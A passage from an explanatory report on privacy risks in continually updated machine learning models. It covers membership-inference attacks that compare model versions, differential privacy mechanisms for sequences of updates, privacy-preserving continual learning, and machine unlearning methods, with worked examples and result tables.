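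Fu and colleagues measure success with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose Ruth's sentence was in the training data from week 10 to week 23, and the attack estimates week 12 to week 26. Twelve of the 15 estimated weeks are correct, so precision is 80 per cent. Those 12 weeks are among 14 true weeks, so recall is 86 per cent. The F1 is 83 per cent. A stricter version scores whole periods and penalises an attack that breaks one period into fragments. The table gives both, with the stricter score second.

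| Model and data | New attack | Testing each version separately | Comparing neighbouring versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, film reviews | 91 / 84 | 78 / 57 | 58 / 56 |
| GPT-2, newsgroup posts | 84 / 76 | 65 / 47 | 41 / 46 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 79 / 71 | 70 / 42 | 51 / 35 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions and answers | 90 / 91 | 66 / 50 | 38 / 16 |

On the film reviews, the attack identified the exact update that introduced a record 81 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for testing each version separately. It also worked when the shadow models did not match the real one exactly. Training them on a different dataset lowered F1 by at most 5 points. The largest drop, up to 18 points, came when the shadow model's updates were much larger than the real ones.

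The scores call for some caution. In another Llama test, the attack on separate versions marked records as present almost all the time, and this crude answer still got an F1 of 74. More importantly, every test record had been in the training data at some point, so the experiments do not show how often the attack would wrongly report a period of membership for someone whose data the company never used. This is the error that would matter most to a person wrongly suspected of being ill.

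The removals were also more forceful than ordinary forgetting. One method trained the model on wrong answers for the records being removed. A product that stops using old messages would probably reveal less about them when its model versions are compared.

Fu and colleagues found that larger updates made it easier to tell when a record was in the training data, whereas Jagielski and colleagues, like Salem and colleagues, found that larger updates hid individual records better. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger updates change the model more, so their effects last longer. The results are hard to compare directly because Fu and colleagues also include removals and score attacks on how well they recover a record's whole history. Large updates alone are therefore not a reliable way to hide individual records.

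### Three defences and their cost

Fu and colleagues tested three defences. In the simplest, the model returns its answer without probabilities. The second, dropout, switches off a random share of the network's units in training and when the model answers queries. The third is differential privacy, with one budget for the whole sequence of updates. The table shows the attack's F1 for individual versions and the model's accuracy on new data.

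| Defence | F1, film reviews | Accuracy, film reviews | F1, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 43.3% | 78 | 72.1% |
| Answers only | 88 | 43.3% | 76 | 72.1% |
| Dropout, 30% of units | 75 | 40.1% | 74 | 71.2% |
| Dropout, 50% of units | 58 | 41.2% | 61 | 71.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 30 | 36 | 40.1% | 40 | 52.3% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 17 | 38.4% | 26 | 41.3% |

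Hiding the probabilities hardly helped, because the film-review model had badly overfitted. It was right on about 99 per cent of its training reviews and 43 per cent of new ones, so a correct answer was itself strong evidence of membership. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an old version adds nothing to an attack that can see only whether each answer is right, but their proof covers a single update. A long series of right and wrong answers contains more information than one pair. Hiding probabilities might work better for a model that generalises well.

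Fu and colleagues judge that dropout offers the best balance. Their results support this for photographs, where differential privacy reduced accuracy by 20 points or more. For film reviews, differential privacy at ε = 30 looks like the better choice, because it was about as accurate as the dropout models and cut the attack's score much further. Dropout may also be weaker than it appears, because its randomness changes from query to query and an attacker could repeat the same query many times and average the answers. Fu and colleagues do not consider this attack.

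The privacy guarantee was weak. Its δ was one in 2,000, and the film-review dataset has 8,544 records, so a procedure that published about four records outright could satisfy that δ. The low F1 scores are evidence that this attack failed, but not that the guarantee was strong.

Storing the model's weights at lower precision also made the attack harder. F1 fell from 90 to 80 with 8-bit weights and to 63 with 4-bit weights, even though the attacker knew the method and copied it. Developers often compress models this way to fit them on phones, so some products may get a little protection unintentionally.

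### Who can query old versions

All these attacks need at least two versions of a model, which are easy to obtain for many products. A keyboard company sends each version to customers' phones, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that some people are slow to install updates and others may have copied the old model. Customers of a commercial language model can often choose between dated versions, and Fu and colleagues give OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as an example. They also name two business platforms, DataRobot and H2O MLOps, that keep several versions available. Providers have good reason to do this, since a customer's software may depend on a model that does not change.

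Participants in federated training receive the shared model each round, so a hospital that takes part in every round has an unbroken series of versions.

Customers of a service like Cursor's Composer may see only the current version, but an attacker can ask the same questions after each release and save the answers. In attacks that look for a particular record, the attacker has to know in advance which record to ask about. If Ruth's employer began to suspect her illness only in June, saved answers from March would be of little use unless they happened to cover it. The attack of Salem and colleagues doesn't have this limit, because its 100 test inputs need not relate to anyone. An attacker could save the model's answers to them after every release and decide later which update to investigate.

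Withdrawing old versions would therefore stop the employer who starts in June, but not someone who had already saved the relevant answers or the weights. Withdrawing only some versions also weakens the attack. When Fu and colleagues let the attacker see a random half of the film-review model's 80 versions, F1 fell from 90 to 73. With a quarter of them it fell to 48, which may be no better than always guessing that the record was present. The attack cannot detect a record that entered and left the training data between two versions the attacker saw.

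Releasing fewer versions is more reliable, since nobody can save a version that was never released. If the clinic published its mean after every 1,000 patients instead of every 100, the attacker could recover only the average of the latest 1,000, and the chance of detecting the unusual patient would fall from 37 to 4.5 per cent. For a language model, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that returning only the new version's few most likely words also reduced what an attacker could learn by comparing versions. Product needs will often conflict with releasing fewer versions, and a version retrained after a deletion request adds another pair to compare.

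The company may be unable to withdraw some earlier versions. If it started with a publicly downloadable model and then trained it on private messages, anyone can get the version from before the first update.

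## Differential privacy over a sequence of updates

A company cannot recall model versions that people have already saved, so it has to limit what each version reveals before releasing it. Differential privacy can set a single limit on what a whole series of releases reveals. That limit depends on how often one person's data enters the training.

### Clipping, noise and a running total

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It clips each example's gradient and adds noise, the same defence that weakens gradient inversion, and it sets the noise in proportion to the clipping limit. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, write one step as

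θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η / |B|) · ( Σ clip(∇ℓ(θₜ; dᵢ), L) + N(0, L²σ²) )

θₜ is the weights before the step, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the examples dᵢ in the batch B. The clip function shortens any gradient longer than L to length L. N(0, L²σ²) is Gaussian noise with standard deviation Lσ, drawn separately for each weight.

In a model with two weights, with L and σ both equal to 1, a gradient of (3, 4) for one of Ruth's sentences has length 5, and clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Including her sentence then shifts the sum by at most one standard deviation of the noise. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, use this shift, μ = 1/σ, as a measure of privacy. An attacker who sees the result can do no better than someone guessing from one number whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or on μ. In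 the clinic example, a shift of 2 gave a 37 per cent chance of detection at a 1 per cent risk of false alarm. At μ = 1, the chance is 9 per cent at the same false-alarm risk.

Each additional step that uses Ruth's sentence gives the attacker more evidence. If the noise in each step is independent, T steps multiply μ by √T, so a hundred steps at σ = 1 would leave her with almost no protection. Software called a privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss. Developers usually choose ε and δ first, then use the accountant to calculate how much noise the training needs.

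Random sampling reduces the noise needed for a given guarantee. If each step picks k of n examples at random, an outsider does not know whether Ruth's sentence took part, and the noise required in that step falls roughly by the factor k/n. A batch of 1,000 out of a million needs about a thousandth of the noise. A continual learner can sample at random within this month's data, but not from months that it has deleted or not yet collected. Kairouz and colleagues add that a system trained on phones can rarely sample properly, because it has little control over which phones are available.

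DP-SGD's guarantee covers every intermediate model as well as the last one, so it also limits attacks that compare versions. Later training does not weaken the guarantee as long as the company never uses Ruth's data again. By the post-processing property, anything computed from the noisy weights without her data, including a hundred further updates on other people's messages, reveals no more about her than the noisy weights did.

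### One task or ten

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one record. A continual learner receives a sequence of datasets, so the definition needs a version for sequences. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, call two sequences task-wise adjacent if they are identical except that the datasets for any one task differ by a single record. Training is task-wise (ε, δ)-differentially private if the usual inequality holds for the whole series of released models and for every such pair of sequences.

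Suppose a hospital trains on ten monthly tasks, each with ε = 1. A patient whose record appears only in April's task has a total ε of 1, because the other nine tasks never use that record. Researchers call this parallel composition. If a patient has a new record every month, basic composition gives a total ε of 10, and the ten values of δ also add up. An attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 73 per cent sure that the April patient was in the data, and at most 99.995 per cent sure that the monthly patient was.

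Adding up the ε of each task overstates the total privacy loss. If Gaussian noise gives each task ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, an exact calculation puts the total after ten tasks at about 3.6 for the same δ. After 52 weekly tasks it is about 9.6, whereas addition gives 52. But the total keeps growing as long as a person keeps contributing data, so a system that runs for years has to use a smaller ε for each task or eventually stop using that person's data.

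The decision to release a model can leak information. If the hospital skips its release in months without new patients, each release reveals that at least one new patient arrived that month. Tobaben and colleagues show that no ε can bound this leak, and they recommend releasing a model for every task, even if the model is untrained. Their definition assumes that adding one record leaves the other tasks unchanged, which may not hold for the user streams in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*.

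### Eight updates and a tree

Under plain gradient descent, the weights after t steps equal the starting weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. Releasing each new version therefore amounts to publishing an updated running total, much as the clinic did with its average. Around 2010, Cynthia Dwork and other researchers found a way to publish running totals with far less noise by arranging the updates in a binary tree.

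With eight updates, the system calculates 15 partial sums: the eight single updates, four pairs, two groups of four, and the total of all eight. It adds noise to each sum once, then builds every release from as few of these noisy sums as possible.

| Release after update | Noisy sums that the system adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2 and 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4 and 5 |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5–6 |
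| 7 | 1–4, 5–6 and 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

A record in update 3 enters four sums, which cover update 3 alone, updates 3–4, updates 1–4 and updates 1–8. A record in any other update also enters four sums, and each release adds at most three noisy sums.

Because each record affects four sums, each sum needs four times the noise variance that DP-SGD would add to one update. The noisiest release, after update 7, adds three sums and so has 3 × 4 = 12 units of variance. If the system instead added independent noise to each update, the noisiest release would have 8 units, so the tree does worse at this size. The two methods are about equal at 32 updates. At 1,024 updates, each record enters 11 sums and each release adds at most ten, so the noisiest release has 110 units, compared with 1,024 for independent noise.

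Kairouz and colleagues used the tree to train neural networks in a method called DP-FTRL, named after "follow the regularized leader", an older algorithm for learning from a stream. It does not need random sampling, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the data. In their experiments, it was clearly more accurate at every privacy level than DP-SGD without the privacy benefit of sampling. It was also more accurate than DP-SGD with that benefit when ε was moderate or large. Google later used this kind of noise to train Gboard models.

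### Noise that later steps cancel

The tree saves noise by using the same noisy sum in several releases. Other methods subtract part of the earlier noise in later steps. In the simplest version that Pillutla and colleagues describe, each step adds fresh noise zₜ to the gradient gₜ and takes back a fraction λ of the previous step's noise:

ĝₜ = gₜ + zₜ − λzₜ₋₁

When λ = 0, this is DP-SGD. A larger λ cancels more of the noise in the running total but requires larger fresh noise for the same guarantee. With 100 updates and λ = 0.9, the fresh noise needs a standard deviation 2.3 times as large as in DP-SGD, but the variance of the noise in the final total falls from 100 units to about 10.5.

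Correlated noise makes individual gradients less accurate but their running total more accurate. This is a good trade because the running total determines the model. In a 40-step example with two weights, Pillutla and colleagues found that correlated noise raised the typical error of a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but lowered that of the running total from 6.02 to 2.34.

Matrix factorization is the general form of this idea. If the rows of a matrix G hold the gradients, the running totals are AG, where A has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above it. The designer picks two matrices B and C whose product is A, and the system releases

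A(G + C⁻¹Z) = AG + BZ

where Z is independent noise. C determines how large Z must be for a given level of privacy, and B determines how much of that noise reaches the released models. The designer searches for the pair that gives the smallest error. DP-SGD and the tree both correspond to particular choices of B and C.

*Back to Square Roots* (2025) explains that a system running such a method generates fresh noise at each step and keeps part of the old noise in a buffer. The buffer contains no personal data, but it has to stay secret because an intruder who copied the noise could subtract it from the released models.

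### Why the gap between contributions matters

The discussion so far has assumed that each record takes part in one update, but a phone that returns every few days takes part in many. The first published analysis of DP-FTRL handled this case incorrectly. Kairouz and colleagues explain in a correction that the analysis overlooked that a user who contributes to several updates can enter the same partial sum more than once. With the correction, DP-FTRL outperforms DP-SGD only at a larger ε when training makes many passes over the data.

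Suppose Ruth's phone contributes to updates 3 and 4 of the tree. Her data enters the sums 3 and 4 once each, and the sums 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8 twice each. In the worst case, both contributions push the model in the same direction, which doubles her influence on the sums that contain both. Privacy depends on the squares of these influences, which add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14, compared with 4 for a single contribution. If her phone contributes to updates 1 and 8 instead, only the total of all eight contains both, and the squares add up to 10. For the same privacy guarantee as with one contribution, the standard deviation of the noise has to be 1.9 times as large in the first case and 1.6 times as large in the second.

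A minimum gap between a person's contributions also limits how many they can make. *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) uses the rule that contributions at least b steps apart can number at most n/b in n steps, rounded up. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) designs the noise for one specific pattern, such as six contributions 342 steps apart. The guarantee then depends on the schedule, and a phone that contributes again too early invalidates the calculation. Google's older system made each phone wait days between contributions partly for this reason.

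Replay works against such spacing because it reuses old records, sometimes at every step. A privacy guarantee for the model must account for each reuse.

### Early methods and their memories

The first methods to combine differential privacy with continual learning tried to limit the privacy loss from replay. In 2019, Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal trained a generator with differential privacy and replayed its output, which adds no privacy loss because generating samples only post-processes the private model. Tobaben and colleagues note that published results for methods using private synthetic examples cover only two simple image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

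Desai, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning with Differential Privacy*, kept real examples in an episodic memory, another name for a replay buffer. They built on A-GEM, an existing method that calculates one gradient, g, on the new data and another, g_ref, on examples from the memory. If a step that reduces the error on new data would raise it on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

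g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref

For example, if g is (1, −1) and g_ref is (0, 1), the result is (1, 0). The model still learns from the new data through its first weight, but the second weight, where the two gradients disagree, does not change. Desai and colleagues made this private by clipping both gradients and adding noise to them.

Every new task reads the memory again, which makes the total privacy budget hard to calculate. *Lifelong DP* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a naive approach, which it attributes to Desai and colleagues, that takes the largest budget of any task as the total. This would be correct if each record were used in only one task, but a stored record is used in every later task too. If a record uses ε = 0.5 in its own task and 0.5 in each of nine later tasks, its total under basic composition is 5. Tobaben and colleagues instead read Desai and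 colleagues as adding up the budgets, and object to their definition of adjacency. That definition compares the combined data from all tasks, so two histories with the same records in a different order count as neighbours even if no single month's data match.

Lai and colleagues wanted one fixed ε that holds however many tasks follow, a guarantee they call Lifelong DP. Their algorithm adds noise to the inputs and to a hidden layer of the network, and calculates everything else from these noisy values. Rereading the memory then uses no more of the privacy budget, just as a phone's repeated reports reveal no more than its memoized answer. They tested the algorithm on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on sensor data about people's movements. *Differential Privacy Preservation in Robust Continual Learning* (Hassanpour, Moradikia and colleagues, 2022) also aims for continuous training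 that does not run out of budget. According to Tobaben and colleagues, its model has to be told which task an input belongs to, which makes the problem easier.

Tobaben and colleagues object more broadly that the methods of Desai, Lai, Hassanpour and their colleagues all keep an unprotected memory of real examples from task to task. The privacy guarantees for the released models can still hold, but over several years the memory may leak by accident or break the GDPR's rules on data minimization and storage. Tobaben and colleagues therefore let nothing derived from personal data pass between tasks unless it already satisfies differential privacy.

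### A diagnosis in the list of answers

Even if a classifier's weights are private, its list of possible answers may not be. Tobaben and colleagues illustrate this with two medical datasets that are identical except that the second contains one more patient. The first has only the labels "Healthy" and "Type 1", and the extra patient is the only one labelled "Type 2". A classifier trained on the second dataset has three possible answers instead of two, so an attacker who knows about this patient's record can tell with certainty whether the hospital trained on it, without querying the model.

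No privacy budget allows this. The chance that "Type 2" appears on the list is 0 without the patient and 1 with the patient, so the definition of differential privacy would require

1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

which is possible only if δ is at least 1. Adding more noise to the weights makes no difference, because the leak is in the list.

Tobaben and colleagues present this as a conceptual example and did not attack a real system. The leak can occur in any classifier, but it matters most in continual learning, where new classes keep arriving and an observer can see when each one first appeared. If a small clinic's model adds the class "multiple sclerosis" in April, someone in that month's data had the disease. Earlier work missed the problem, perhaps because standard benchmarks use a fixed, public list of classes. The list of words a keyboard can suggest can leak information in the same way, so Google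 uses differential privacy when it searches for new Gboard words.

One remedy is to release the list privately. The hospital counts the records for each diagnosis, adds random noise to the count, and includes the diagnosis only if the result exceeds a threshold k. Tobaben and colleagues use a mechanism from Damien Desfontaines and colleagues that keeps as many classes as differential privacy allows. Its threshold is

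k = (1/ε) · ln( (e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ) )

rounded up. With ε = 1 and δ at one in ten million, k is 16. A diagnosis with a single patient then gets onto the list at most once in ten million times, and one with 12 patients is left out more than 99 per cent of the time. A diagnosis with 20 patients gets onto the list about 99 per cent of the time. The cost is that the model cannot learn rare diseases, and Tobaben and colleagues prove that any private method of choosing the list has to drop small classes.

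The other remedy is to use a list that does not depend on the patients, such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The model has an output for every disease on the list, whether or not any patient has it. If a patient's diagnosis is missing from the list, the hospital can record it under a broader category or leave that record out. Using such a list takes none of the privacy budget, but the developer has to know in advance roughly which classes will occur.

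### What privacy costs in accuracy

Tobaben and colleagues tested both remedies with two ways of learning from a pre-trained image model. One leaves the model unchanged and stores a noisy sum of feature vectors for each class, then assigns a new image to the class whose sum points in the most similar direction. The sum resembles a prototype, but the noise prevents anyone from recovering the newest patient's features by subtraction, and storing a sum avoids releasing the number of patients. The other method uses DP-SGD to train a small adapter for each task, adjusting about 38,000 of the model's 86 million weights plus a final layer. It then gives the answer with the highest score across all adapters.

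The benchmarks, each with ten tasks, were Split-CIFAR-100, with ten classes of photographs per task, and Split-ImageNet-R, with 20 classes of drawings, cartoons and other depictions per task. The public list had 1,000 times as many classes as the dataset. The table shows the accuracy after the last task, in per cent, and its final column shows the accuracy of private training on all the data at once.

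| Benchmark | Feature sums, released list | Adapters, released list | Feature sums, public list | Adapters, public list | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 80.8 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet-R, ε = 1 | – | – | 10.1 | 27.8 | 56.6 |
| ImageNet-R, ε = 8 | 55.9 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 65.2 | 73.8 |

A model trained privately on the ten tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting, did far worse. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 9 to 10 per cent, about what it would score if it remembered only the last task. On ImageNet-R, it reached 1.5 per cent at ε = 1 and 23.5 per cent at ε = 8. Tobaben and colleagues also compared their own two methods with an improved version of Desai and colleagues' method, which used the same pre-trained model and a memory of 50 images per class for CIFAR-100 and 20 for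 ImageNet-R. Their own methods used no memory and were more accurate at both ε = 1 and ε = 8.

Privacy lowers accuracy much more on ImageNet-R than on CIFAR-100. With the ordinary list of classes and no privacy, the adapters reached 74.3 per cent on ImageNet-R, compared with 64.9 at ε = 8 and 33.2 at ε = 1. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while ImageNet-R has between 41 and 334, and the same amount of noise has a larger effect when there are fewer images. A hospital dataset with a few dozen patients per diagnosis would be closer to ImageNet-R.

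The released list worked well on these benchmarks partly because each class appeared in only one task, so all its images counted towards the threshold together. When half the classes were instead spread evenly over the ten tasks, the feature sums on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1 fell to 44.2 per cent with a released list but stayed at 73.2 with the public list. Each task then had about 50 images of such a class. If the list gets a tenth of the budget, the threshold at δ = 0.00001 is 86, which few classes of 50 images would pass. Giving the list more of the budget leaves less for training. Hospitals see the same diagnoses every month, so this version of the test is more realistic. At ε = 8, spreading the classes made almost no difference.

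The reported budgets leave out the leakage from tuning. Tobaben and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, on sensitive data without counting this in ε, and they say this omission is common practice.

### Noise and forgetting

In *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on 20 tasks in turn, comparing private training at ε = 3 with ordinary training. Both learned new tasks about equally well. Fifteen tasks later, the private version got 44.2 per cent of the early tasks' test images right, compared with 51.2 per cent for the ordinary one. Most of the accuracy loss therefore came from noise in later updates, which disturbed what the model had already learned.

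They used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the large weight matrices unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. If the system adds noise to both, the errors multiply as well as add. With noise ξ_B and ξ_A, the correction is off by

Bξ_A + ξ_B A + ξ_B ξ_A

Keeping A fixed leaves only the term ξ_B A. Liu and colleagues' method, DP-SPA, fixes A before it looks at a task's data. Half of A's directions come from earlier private updates and half from the public pre-trained weights, so choosing them uses none of the privacy budget. After training on a task, the method shrinks the update along directions that earlier tasks relied on, and it shrinks the update most along the directions they relied on most. The table shows the final accuracy on ImageNet-R after 20 tasks.

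| ε | Noise on both matrices | A fixed at random | DP-SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 34.5% | 48.7% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 64.5% | 68.1% |

With ten tasks, DP-SPA reached 71.9 per cent at ε = 3, while the adapters of Tobaben and colleagues reached 64.9 per cent at the looser ε = 8. Both teams started from the same type of pre-trained model, but their experiments differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough sign of progress. The proof for DP-SPA assumes that the division of data into tasks is public and that each record belongs to exactly one task. If a task's classes are taken directly from its private records, the list of classes still needs separate protection.

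### Whether the starting model is public

Both teams started from a model trained on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection that they treat as public, and their ε does not cover anyone in it. Tobaben and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr and colleagues' argument that if the pre-training data contains private information, the guarantee for the later data becomes meaningless. The guarantee still holds formally for the later data, but it does little for someone who appears in both collections. If Ruth once described her illness on a web forum, and the company trained its starting model on that forum, noise added to the keyboard's weekly updates would not hide what the model had already learned from her posts.

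For a continually trained model, the starting point also includes the company's own earlier training. A company that introduces DP-SGD in June protects the people whose messages arrive from June onwards. The messages it trained on in March without noise have no privacy guarantee, and every later version of the model starts from weights trained on them.

Pre-training also raises the accuracy figures above what many developers could expect. ImageNet-R shows the same kinds of object as ImageNet, so the starting model has already learned something about them. When Tobaben and colleagues used five unrelated tasks, including house numbers and pictures of clothing, the feature sums reached only 58.5 per cent at ε = 1 and 59.9 per cent with no privacy. The unchanged pre-trained model limited accuracy there, so a looser privacy budget would have helped little. The adapters, which can adjust the model,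 reached 79.7 per cent at ε = 1. Medical scans may differ even more from web photographs. Some pre-training collections carry less privacy risk, such as PASS, which was built to replace ImageNet and contains no people. Choosing between starting models by testing them on the private data can also leak information about that data.

### One sentence or one person

Most of these results protect a single record. Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers one image in one task, and Tobaben and colleagues' experiments assume that each person's data appears in only one task. Neither fits a keyboard model, which can train on many sentences from the same person over several updates. If each sentence has ε = 1, Ruth's forty one-sentence messages about her diagnosis have a combined ε of 40 under basic composition, so e^ε is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

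User-level privacy treats all of one person's data as a single record, and Pillutla and colleagues say it is usually necessary in practice. At each step, the system sums a person's gradients and clips the total, so a SwiftKey user with 67,000 sentences can move the model no further in that step than one with 20. Federated learning suits this approach because each phone already combines its owner's data into one update. The guarantee must also account for how many updates each person contributes to over the life of the model.

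*Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (2025) instead sets a privacy budget for each token. It scores each token's sensitivity using the model's behaviour and statistics from the text collection, then adjusts the noise to the score. This could avoid unnecessary noise for ordinary words, but private facts often consist of ordinary words. The scores also come from the private text, so a full privacy guarantee would have to cover them.

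User-level privacy in an endless stream requires a stopping rule. Lai and colleagues describe a policy that ends all training once the total privacy budget reaches a limit. A company could instead cap each person's contributions and keep training on people who haven't reached the cap. With a cap of eight weekly updates, a keyboard that began learning from Ruth in the first week of March would stop learning from her at the end of April, before it could learn the names of any drugs she started taking in May.

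## Deleting a person's data from a model that keeps learning

Even if the company stops learning from Ruth at the end of April, the model keeps whatever it learned from her in March. When she asks for deletion in June, the company can find and erase her messages, but changing the models trained on them is harder. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model without full retraining. Researchers usually judge it by comparing the resulting model with the one the company would have had if Ruth had never contributed.

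### Where her messages may survive

| Place | What may remain | What deletion takes |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and backups | Her full text, with account and time | Erasing the live copy and every backup |
| Replay buffer | Some of her sentences | Finding them, which requires a record of who wrote what |
| Stored features and prototypes | Features of her sentences, or her share of an average | Deleting the features and recalculating the average |
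| Generator | Near-copies of her sentences in its output | Retraining it, and any generator trained on its output |
| Old checkpoints | The weights from every week since March | Deleting all of them |
| Current weights | Traces from March and from later replay | Retraining or unlearning |
| Models trained to imitate earlier ones | Whatever they picked up from the earlier models' answers | Retraining them on answers from a clean model |

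The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists backups among the difficulties that organisations have with erasure. If the company restores an old backup after a crash in July, Ruth's messages return and the next weekly update trains on them. To prevent this, the company has to keep a list of deletion requests and repeat those deletions after every restoration.

DER++, a popular replay method, stores each example together with the scores the model gave it at the time, and later trains the model to reproduce those scores. A sentence that another user typed in April is stored with scores from a model trained on Ruth's March messages. Deleting Ruth's messages leaves those scores in place, which is easy to overlook. The scores probably reveal very little about any one person, but exact deletion would require recalculating them.

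### Retraining only the affected part

The surest way to remove Ruth's influence is to retrain without her data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that reduces the computation this takes, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote or an average. The models never exchange updates, so deleting a record means retraining only one of them.

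Slicing further reduces the retraining work. Within a shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. With four equal slices, the stages train on one, two, three and then four slices, for ten units of work. Deleting a record from the last slice requires repeating four units, and deleting one from the first requires repeating all ten, with an average of 7.5 across the four slices. With many slices, the average falls towards two thirds of the original work. A single random deletion with 20 shards and 50 slices would therefore require about 3.4 per cent of the work of full retraining.

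The measured savings were smaller, because several deletions affect several shards. With those settings, Bourtoule and colleagues made eight deletions 4.6 times faster on a set of shopping records and 18 deletions 2.5 times faster on pictures of house numbers, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, 39 deletions were only 1.4 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the top five answers) fell by 19 points. Starting from a pre-trained network reduced that loss to about two points. Sharding stopped saving time once there were about three times as many requests as shards.

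If the company split its data at random into 20 shards, Ruth's forty sentences would probably land in about 17 of them, and deleting her data would mean retraining the model for each of those shards. The company should therefore put all of a person's data in one shard. Each phone would then need 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the users. At the size of SwiftKey's model, they would take up about 120 megabytes.

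### Everything after the deleted record

Deletion takes a lot of computation under continual training because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Removing a message from March changes the starting point for April, and therefore for May.

Suppose the company has run 104 weekly updates at $1,000 each, and Ruth's first message about her illness arrived 13 weeks ago. If the company has a checkpoint from just before that message, it can repeat 13 updates for $13,000 instead of all 104 for $104,000. If it has also divided the data by person into 20 shards, it can repeat those 13 updates for her shard alone, for $650. Deleting the data of a user whose data entered in the first week would cost $5,200 even with shards.

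Without shards, the oldest record in a batch of requests determines where retraining starts. If nine people each delete one record from a random point in the two years, the oldest is on average about a tenth of the way in, so the company has to repeat about 90 per cent of the training.

Retraining also requires everyone else's data from those 13 weeks. A strict continual learner has already discarded it, and so has a company that deletes its logs after 30 days. Keeping the data to make exact deletion possible for Ruth would expose millions of other people for longer.

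### Subtracting an old update

Approximate methods change the current weights instead of repeating the training. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, worked out how to do this for a continual learner that minimises

error on the new task + (λ/2) · ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

The second term penalises moving the weights w away from their previous values, and a larger λ means less change.

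Suppose the model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each week's data has an ideal value for it. If the penalty pulls the weight toward its previous value as strongly as the data pulls it toward the ideal, every update moves the weight halfway to that week's ideal. With ideals of 4, 8, 1 and 3, the weight goes to 2, 5, 3 and 3. Without the second week's data, it would go to 2, 1.5 and 2.25.

The company can get the same result without retraining if it saved the change from week two, which was +3. The next two updates each halved that change, to 1.5 and then 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from the model's current value of 3 gives 2.25, exactly what retraining gives.

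In a neural network, later updates shrink an old change by different amounts in different directions, depending on the curvature of the error in each direction. The method therefore stores an estimate of this curvature for each task along with the change in weights. The subtraction is still only approximate, so the company adds noise to the published model to hide the remaining difference. The resulting guarantee, called certified unlearning, requires the published model to satisfy the differential privacy inequality when compared with a model retrained without the deleted data.

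Hu and colleagues also analysed a method that stores nothing and does not edit the weights to delete data, relying instead on forgetting and noise. In the one-weight example, 13 further updates would shrink Ruth's influence to 1/8,192 of its original size, but they would shrink the influence of everyone else's March data just as much. If a stronger penalty kept 95 per cent of old changes at each update, the model would retain more of what it had learned, but about half of Ruth's influence would remain after 13 updates.

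The methods were compared on 30 tasks made from CIFAR-100, with training limited to the last layers of a pre-trained network. The error is the distance between the weights after unlearning and the weights after retraining.

| Method | Running time | Peak memory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Subtraction, detailed curvature | 269 s | 5,679 MB | 0.009 |
| Subtraction, simplified curvature | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.009 |
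| The same, discarding records after each deletion | 278 s | 1,114 MB | 0.045 |
| Forgetting and noise only | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.084 |

With detailed curvature, the final error was about twice as large when requests concerned tasks from before the previous deletion as when they came in order. Real requests will often come out of order, because people choose when to ask.

The method has several privacy gaps. It removes whole tasks, though Hu and colleagues say it extends to individual records. The most accurate version keeps using the weight changes from deleted tasks, and an intruder might be able to invert these changes to recover data, as with model updates. The method adds noise only to the published model, and the company continues training from internal weights that may still contain traces of the deleted data, although an extension covers those weights too.

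### Planning for deletion before training

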